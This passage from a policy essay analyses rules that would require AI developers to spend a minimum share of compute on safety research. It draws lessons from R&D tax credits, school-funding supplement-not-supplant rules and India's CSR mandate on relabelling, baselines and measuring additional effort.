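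Some of this work would be unsafe to publish. A detailed description of how a developer monitors its models could help someone evade the monitoring, and a list of unrepaired security weaknesses would help an attacker. Exceptions can deal with the obvious cases, but for each one an auditor must judge whether secrecy is justified, and a developer that wants to hide capability work has an incentive to claim that it is. If there are enough exceptions, the regulator will again have to judge the purpose of the research.

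As an alternative, the AI Futures Project suggests letting developers keep the research private. Auditors inside the company would check that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the developer would gain by using any capability findings in its best models. The regulator would then adjust the floor based on that estimate. This option has the considerable advantage of letting researchers work with the real code. But it would also require the kind of detailed judgement that took the arbitrators in Canada years, and here the research changes much faster and the developer has far more at stake. The group thinks publication is the better choice but calls this option competitive.

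Combining publication with private audits might have fewer drawbacks than either alone. A law could require developers to publish one part of the required share and let auditors assess a smaller private part, limited to testing and securing the developer's own models. Developers would have less reason to move people away from that work, and auditors would have fewer disputes to settle. But the law would need two sets of rules, and developers would argue about the boundary between them.

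Another of the group's ideas would make the problem worse. The group separately proposes letting developers use only older models to help with AI research. It would ideally make an exception for safety work, but not if that made the rule too complex or too easy to game. To keep developers from using the exception for capability research, the group mentions the option of banning safety research outside the published share. C could then exceed the minimum only with work it was willing to give to its rivals, so the law would forbid some of the voluntary research it was meant to encourage.

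### What a low starting level can test

The group would start at about 5 percent in case publication fails, and adjust the rules until the compute seemed to be producing safety progress without much capability progress. It would raise the level towards 25 percent only after that.

Gan gives some support for running a trial first. In the model of a single developer, a regulator loses little by committing to a constant safety share before it knows how productive safety research will be, unless that research also advances capabilities. If it does, the rule may cost much more or less than expected. A trial would therefore be most useful for measuring how much the safety compute speeds up capabilities, which the group also wants to watch.

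A trial at 5 percent is less informative about whether the rule produces new research. If B and C already publish more than 5 units of safety research each, they can comply with their existing work. Only A has to add research, and it needs just 3 more units. The regulator would see full compliance, good published research and little sign of capability work, but nearly all of the research would come from projects that existed before the law. The regulator might then conclude that the requirement could be raised to 25 percent. At that level, all three developers would have to find a lot of new work, and they would be under far more pressure than in the trial to fill the share with whatever was available.

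Small gaps are also the easiest to fill by relabelling existing work. Chen and colleagues estimated that companies could overstate their research slightly at little cost, but that the cost rose quickly as the relabelled fraction grew. A might find 3 units of existing work that an auditor would accept. It would have more trouble finding 23, unless the definition was loose enough to include its main product. A low minimum could therefore lead to proportionally more relabelling than a high one, so a disappointing trial of a low minimum wouldn't prove that a higher one would fail.

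The trial would be more useful if the regulator recorded each developer's safety work, including private work, before the trial began and then looked at what had changed. It could check whether A's 3 units came from new projects or old ones, and whether C's private testing shrank as its publications grew. With three developers, the answers would be imprecise, but the regulator would at least have checked for new research before raising the floor fivefold.

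## Rules designed to keep effort above the floor

A floor of 10 percent gives developer C no legal reason to stay at 20 percent. Lawmakers could pay C for its extra research, forbid it to cut back, let it count the excess toward later years, publish its percentage, or base its rivals' floors on that percentage. Governments have tried most of these rules in other fields, and some of the rules gave people new reasons to do less.

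### Paying only for increases

In March 2025, ARI began pressing Republicans in Congress to include its AI security tax credit in that year's budget package, Axios reported. The credit would cover 25 percent of qualifying spending for developers that spent more than they had the year before, published their findings and kept a public policy for managing risk. It would expire after ten years.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, illustrates the appeal of an incremental research credit in *Tax Policy* (2009). Suppose a company would spend $1,000 on research anyway and adds $100 because of a 20 percent credit. If the credit covers all $1,100, the government pays $220 for $100 of new research. If it covers only spending above $1,000, the government pays $20 and the company has the same reason to add the $100. Dimos and colleagues also found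 that research credits work best in this incremental form.

The difficulty is finding the $1,000. ARI uses the previous year's spending. Suppose the credit applies only to the increase, and a developer that earns it every year spends one extra dollar. It gets 25 cents now, but the dollar also raises next year's base, which costs it 25 cents of credit next year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that loss is worth 22.7 cents today:

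real incentive = 25 − 25/1.10 = 2.3 cents.

A credit advertised at 25 percent therefore lowers the price of safety research by about 2 percent. The reduction is also 2.3 percent if the developer increases its spending permanently, because it pays an extra dollar every year, a total worth $11 today, and gets 25 cents once.

For some developers the incentive is negative. If a developer has cut its spending this year and plans to rebuild next year, an extra dollar now earns nothing, because the developer is still below its base, and costs 22.7 cents in later credits. The expiry date would also give developers a reason to save work for the tenth year, when an extra dollar earns the full 25 cents because there is no later credit to lose.

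ARI's wording also allows a more generous credit that applies to all of a developer's qualifying spending once that spending exceeds its previous total. C could then raise its spending from 20 units to 20.1 and receive about 5 units in credit for 0.1 units of new research.

The US research credit started with nearly the same flaw. From 1981 it paid 25 percent of research spending above the average of the previous three years. *An Analysis of the Availability and Incentive Effects* (Gupta, Hwang and Schmidt, 2006) explains that each extra dollar of spending raised the base by 33 cents in each of the next three years, which reduced later credits. At 10 percent interest, those reductions were worth 20.7 cents, leaving 4.3 cents of the original 25-cent credit.

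Fast-growing companies did worse because the base had to be at least half of current spending. A company whose research spending had more than doubled earned only 12.5 cents on an extra dollar, and if its growth then slowed and the ordinary base applied, it later lost 20.7 cents for that dollar. An AI developer whose compute doubles within a year is a fast-growing company of this kind.

*Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending?* cites an estimate by Altshuler that the credit's average effective rate from 1981 to 1984 was less than a tenth of its official rate of 25 percent. GAO calculated that each tax dollar the government gave up between 1981 and 1985 produced 15 to 36 cents of research. In September 1989, GAO's *Tax Policy and Administration* recommended a fixed base that would grow with the economy.

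Congress changed the base that year to each company's 1984–88 ratio of research to sales, multiplied by its recent sales. The credit paid for research above that base, and an extra dollar of research no longer raised the base. Gupta and colleagues estimate that the new version produced about $2.10 of research per tax dollar between 1990 and 1994. Research relative to sales rose by 11.6 percent at high-tech companies that could use the credit and by 2.4 percent at companies that couldn't. But only companies with tax to pay could use it, and profitable companies may have expanded their research for other reasons.

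The new base was a share, much like a recorded safety share, and it became outdated. GAO found that by 2005 about 71 percent of claimants had a frozen ratio so low that the half-of-current-spending rule applied, and that more than half of their credit paid for research they would have done anyway. Many companies no longer had the 1980s records needed to prove their base. In 2006 Congress added an alternative whose base is half of average research spending over the last three years. This brought back part of the original problem, because an extra dollar of spending now reduces later credits by enough to halve the incentive. The Congressional Research Service (2016) lists both versions as still available. Frontier developers change so fast that a base from 2026 might be out of date by 2028.

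Neither kind of base gives C much reason to keep spending 20 percent. If the credit starts at C's frozen 20 percent, C loses no credit by dropping to 10. If it starts at the floor, C earns 2.5 units a year for its 10 excess units and loses 25 cents of credit for every dollar it cuts. GAO would call much of that payment a windfall, because C was already spending the money. But if C would otherwise cut two thirds of its excess, as Indian high spenders did, the 2.5 units could preserve as much as 6.7. That would be a good bargain, though a 25 percent discount may be too small to stop C from cutting.

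### Forbidding substitution

Title I, the main federal programme for American schools with many poor children, has a rule against crowding out. Since 1970, districts have had to use the money to "supplement, not supplant" state and local funds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fiscal Accountability Requirements That Apply to Title I-A*. The statute, reproduced in the Arizona Department of Education's *Welcome to Supplement, not Supplant*, defines those funds as what schools would get "in the absence of such Federal funds", so the rule again depends on a baseline that no official can observe.

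Officials have therefore relied on indirect tests of whether federal money adds to a district's own spending. *Supplement not Supplant*, a handout from Ohio's Cleveland Heights-University Heights City School District, lists several. For example, an auditor presumes a violation if the district spends federal money on a service that another law already requires, or on one that the district paid for with its own money the year before. Under the current test, a district must instead show that its method of dividing state and local money gives each Title I school all that it would receive without Title I funding.

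An AI regulator could copy the year-before test and refuse to count any project a developer funded before the law. Developers would then have a reason to end old projects and restart them under new names. The current test would be harder to copy, because a school district divides its money by formula while a developer's executives decide its safety budget case by case.

For a long time the school rule seems to have achieved little. Gordon's *Do federal grants boost school spending?* (2003) studied the sudden changes in Title I grants that followed each new census. Local governments didn't respond at first, but within three years they had offset a large part of the change. Lee's *Supplanting or Supplementing* (2026) used data from 2008 to 2017 to compare districts on either side of the 15 percent child-poverty mark, where an additional grant begins. Eligible districts raised no less money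 for their day-to-day budgets, but they spent 6 to 7 percent less on capital, mostly because they built less.

Lee suggests that the displacement moved to the budget that regulators don't watch. The anti-substitution rule doesn't fully explain the result for day-to-day budgets, since states had also reformed their funding formulas and grants had become harder to predict. Still, AI rules could cause a similar shift. If a law protected only C's 8 units of published research, C could cut the 12 units it spends on testing and securing its own models.

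Special education has a blunter rule, called maintenance of effort. A district must generally spend at least as much on children with disabilities as it did the year before. The same rule for AI would keep C at 20 even if a weaker signal, its rivals' research or lost motivation made it want to cut. With A and B at 10, the additionality would be the full 12 units.

According to GAO's *Special Education* (2015), states reported that nearly all districts complied. But some officials told GAO that the rule discouraged them from trying new services that needed a temporary spending increase, because they would then have to keep spending at the higher level. Others had cut general education to comply, which also affected the many children with disabilities who spend much of their day in ordinary classrooms. GAO surveyed districts that had expected trouble with the rule, so these complaints may be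 less common elsewhere. Education Week (2015) reported a suggestion to let districts make one-time increases without raising their baseline.

AI developers would face the same problem after an incident. If C wanted to double its safety research for a year, the rule would make the doubling permanent. An exception for one-time increases would help, but C would then call every increase one-time, so the regulator would have to limit how often C could use it.

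The rule is also unfair, because C must spend 20 percent indefinitely for having been careful, while A, which neglected safety, owes only 10. A milder version might let a developer cut its share by at most a tenth each year. C would then need almost seven years to fall from 20 to 10, which is long enough for staff, customers and lawmakers to notice. A temporary increase in spending would cost C much less than under the strict rule.

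C could ask for a waiver in a financial crisis, as school districts can under Title I's maintenance-of-effort rule, but each waiver would encourage lobbying for the next.

### Saving the excess for later years

Since 2021, an Indian company that spends more than the required 2 percent on social causes has been able to count the excess towards its obligations in the next three years. This gives companies a legal benefit for spending above the floor. It also suits research done in bursts, which maintenance-of-effort rules discourage.

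The weakness is that a company can use its saved excess to spend nothing later. Indian high spenders had been giving 10.8 percent of profit on average. With steady profits, one such year would leave 8.8 points of excess, more than the 6 points due over the next three years, so the company could give nothing in those years and still comply. C could likewise spend 20 units one year and none the next. Only its average spending would have to meet the floor, and its most dangerous model might arrive in the year without spending.

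If a company's compute grows, the savings can cancel more safety work than the company did to earn them. Suppose C has 100 units of compute, uses 20 for safety and saves the 10 percentage points above the floor. Next year it has 200 units and must use 20 for safety. If the law lets C carry forward percentage points, the 10 points cancel all 20 units, although C did only 10 units of extra work. If the law carries forward units of compute, C must still use 10. A legislature could also limit how much of any year's requirement the savings can cover. With a limit of one fifth, C would have to do at least 8 units of a required 10, but it would benefit less from exceeding the floor.

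The studies of Indian high spenders cover the years before this change, so they can't show whether it has kept any company above 2 percent.

### Publishing every developer's share

If C spends 20 partly to show that it is careful, a public list showing A at 10 and C at 20 preserves some of that motive. Becker's bill would require developers to publish what they invest in safety. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants frontier developers to voluntarily publish how they divide their compute, but recommends against a legal mandate. Its suggested headings include several kinds of training, other research and serving customers, but not safety, so a developer could fill in every heading without revealing what share of its compute goes to safety.

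Requiring companies to publish their charitable spending did not prevent cutbacks in India. The ten high spenders among its largest companies had to disclose their figures both before and after the law, and they still cut back almost to 2 percent. Disclosure may work better for safety than for charity, since few customers choose a cement company for its giving, while a bank that buys an AI model has reason to care how carefully the developer tested it.

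A published share also gives developers new reasons to misbehave. C would gain by relabelling even though it is already above the floor, because each extra percentage point improves its reputation. Rivals could see how much research C was doing and rely on it, and lawmakers could see how much C was able to do, which is the ratchet problem. If compute is growing quickly, C's share can fall while its safety research grows. A useful list would therefore give audited amounts as well as percentages, and separate research from routine monitoring.

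The Institute for Progress also suggests that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) write guidelines that include an appropriate split between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. The split would not be binding, but it might still become the official standard for how much safety work is enough.

### Tying the floor to the leader

Lawmakers could replace the fixed percentage with a rule that every developer spend at least half the top spender's share. With C the top spender at 20, the floor is again 10, but it now changes when C's share changes.

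| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 2 | 6 | 20 | 28 |
| Half the leader's share, C stays at 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| C rises to 24 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| C falls to 10 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 21 |

If C cares about the total amount of safety research, this rule strongly encourages it to do more, since each unit it adds leads A and B together to add another. The rule also weakens the competitive reason to cut. Each unit C gives up closes its gap with A by one unit under a fixed floor, but by only half a unit under the relative floor, because A cuts too.

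But the rule never binds the leader. If C falls to 10, the total drops to 21, which is less than the developers spent without any law. With a fixed floor of 10, the total would have been 30. A and B would save money whenever C cut back, so they would have a reason to encourage it, and all three could end up spending little without breaking the law.

Basing the floor on last year's leader would bind C, but it would also worsen the ratchet. Suppose every developer must spend at least 80 percent of last year's highest share. If C spends 20 in a good year, it must spend at least 16 the next year, however bad that year is. Under the ordinary ratchet, lawmakers might notice C's spending and raise the floor. Here the formula raises it automatically, so C has a more certain reason to hold back.

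A regulator could avoid this by calculating each developer's floor from the other developers' spending, so that C's spending never raises its own obligation. It could also keep a fixed minimum. With a minimum of 10, if C cut its spending to 10, the total would again be 30. Most of the protection would then come from the fixed minimum, and the relative part would matter only if the leader spent more than 20.

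### Measuring additionality with a handful of developers

GAO had data on thousands of companies and still concluded that policymakers can't know how much research those companies would have done without the tax credit. A regulator of three or six AI developers can't do better with statistics, but it can examine each developer much more closely.

The most useful step is for auditors to record, before there is a law, how each developer used its compute and safety staff in at least two past years, under fixed headings. The records should cover past years because a developer that expects a law can change its future spending but not its old computing logs. They would show what changed, though not why. If C spent 14 percent on safety in 2025 and 20 percent in the alarm of 2026, then 16 percent in 2028 is a rise of 2 points from 2025 but a fall of 4 from 2026. Internal budgets would narrow the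 range. If C's board had planned 18 percent for 2028 before anyone proposed the law, 16 looks like a cut. But plans in an industry that changes this quickly are often wrong within a year.

**Bunching** is weak evidence of a ceiling when there are only a few developers. A and B would stop at 10 under any law that worked, so only developers that had been above the floor can provide evidence of a ceiling. If C's share were otherwise equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20 percent, it would fall between 10 and 11 by chance one time in 20. Eight quarterly reports of 10.2 percent wouldn't be independent evidence, because they all reflect one company's decision. The evidence would be stronger if C's share followed the floor down or up each time lawmakers moved it.

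Monthly figures could show more than annual ones. Suppose A uses the same total compute every month and devotes 8 percent of it to safety from January to November. To average 10 percent for the year, it has to devote 32 percent in December. That jump would be good evidence that the law caused the extra work, but also a reason to doubt that the work was worth much.

Researchers in India learned a lot by comparing companies just above and just below the size at which the law applied, and Lee's study of school districts used the same method. Both studies had many cases near the threshold, while frontier AI may have one or two. A developer just below the threshold could also choose to stay there, use its larger rivals' published research, or raise its spending early because it expects to cross. The comparison would become more useful if a number of developers crossed at different times over several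 years. Even then, it would measure the effect on newly covered companies, which are probably low spenders, and we would learn little about C.

Lawmakers could create a better comparison by starting the requirement at different times for different developers, in an order drawn by lot. This would help separate the law's effect from that of an industry-wide scare, which would affect all the developers at once. With three developers there are six possible orders, so even if the law had no effect, there would be a one in six chance that spending matched the start dates perfectly. The developer that drew the first date could also fairly complain about having to comply before the others.

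The remaining option is to ask about individual projects, as the arbitrators did in the Canadian oil case. An auditor could draw 20 safety projects at random from a developer's list, with larger projects more likely to be picked, and find out who proposed each one, when, and whether it appeared in an earlier plan. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to place staff inside frontier developers, and they could do this audit in weeks instead of years. If 12 of the 20 projects were new, the best estimate of the new share would be 60 percent, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent.

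The answers would be open to dispute. GAO found that for each tax year from 2000 to 2003, examiners who checked large companies' research credits recommended changes that would have cut the claims by 16.5 to 27.1 percent. Companies and examiners disagreed about what counted as research and what records were needed to prove it. Whether the work would have happened anyway is a harder question than either of those. A sample of current projects would also miss projects that C cancelled after the law passed, so auditors would need a list of those too.

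The best project-level evidence may be the requests that a developer turned down. If a safety team asked for compute in 2026, management refused, and the same experiment runs in 2028 under the law, the work very probably adds to voluntary effort. OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly had many such requests refused. Auditors would have to copy the records of refused requests before the law passed, because afterwards a developer would have a reason to invent refusals.
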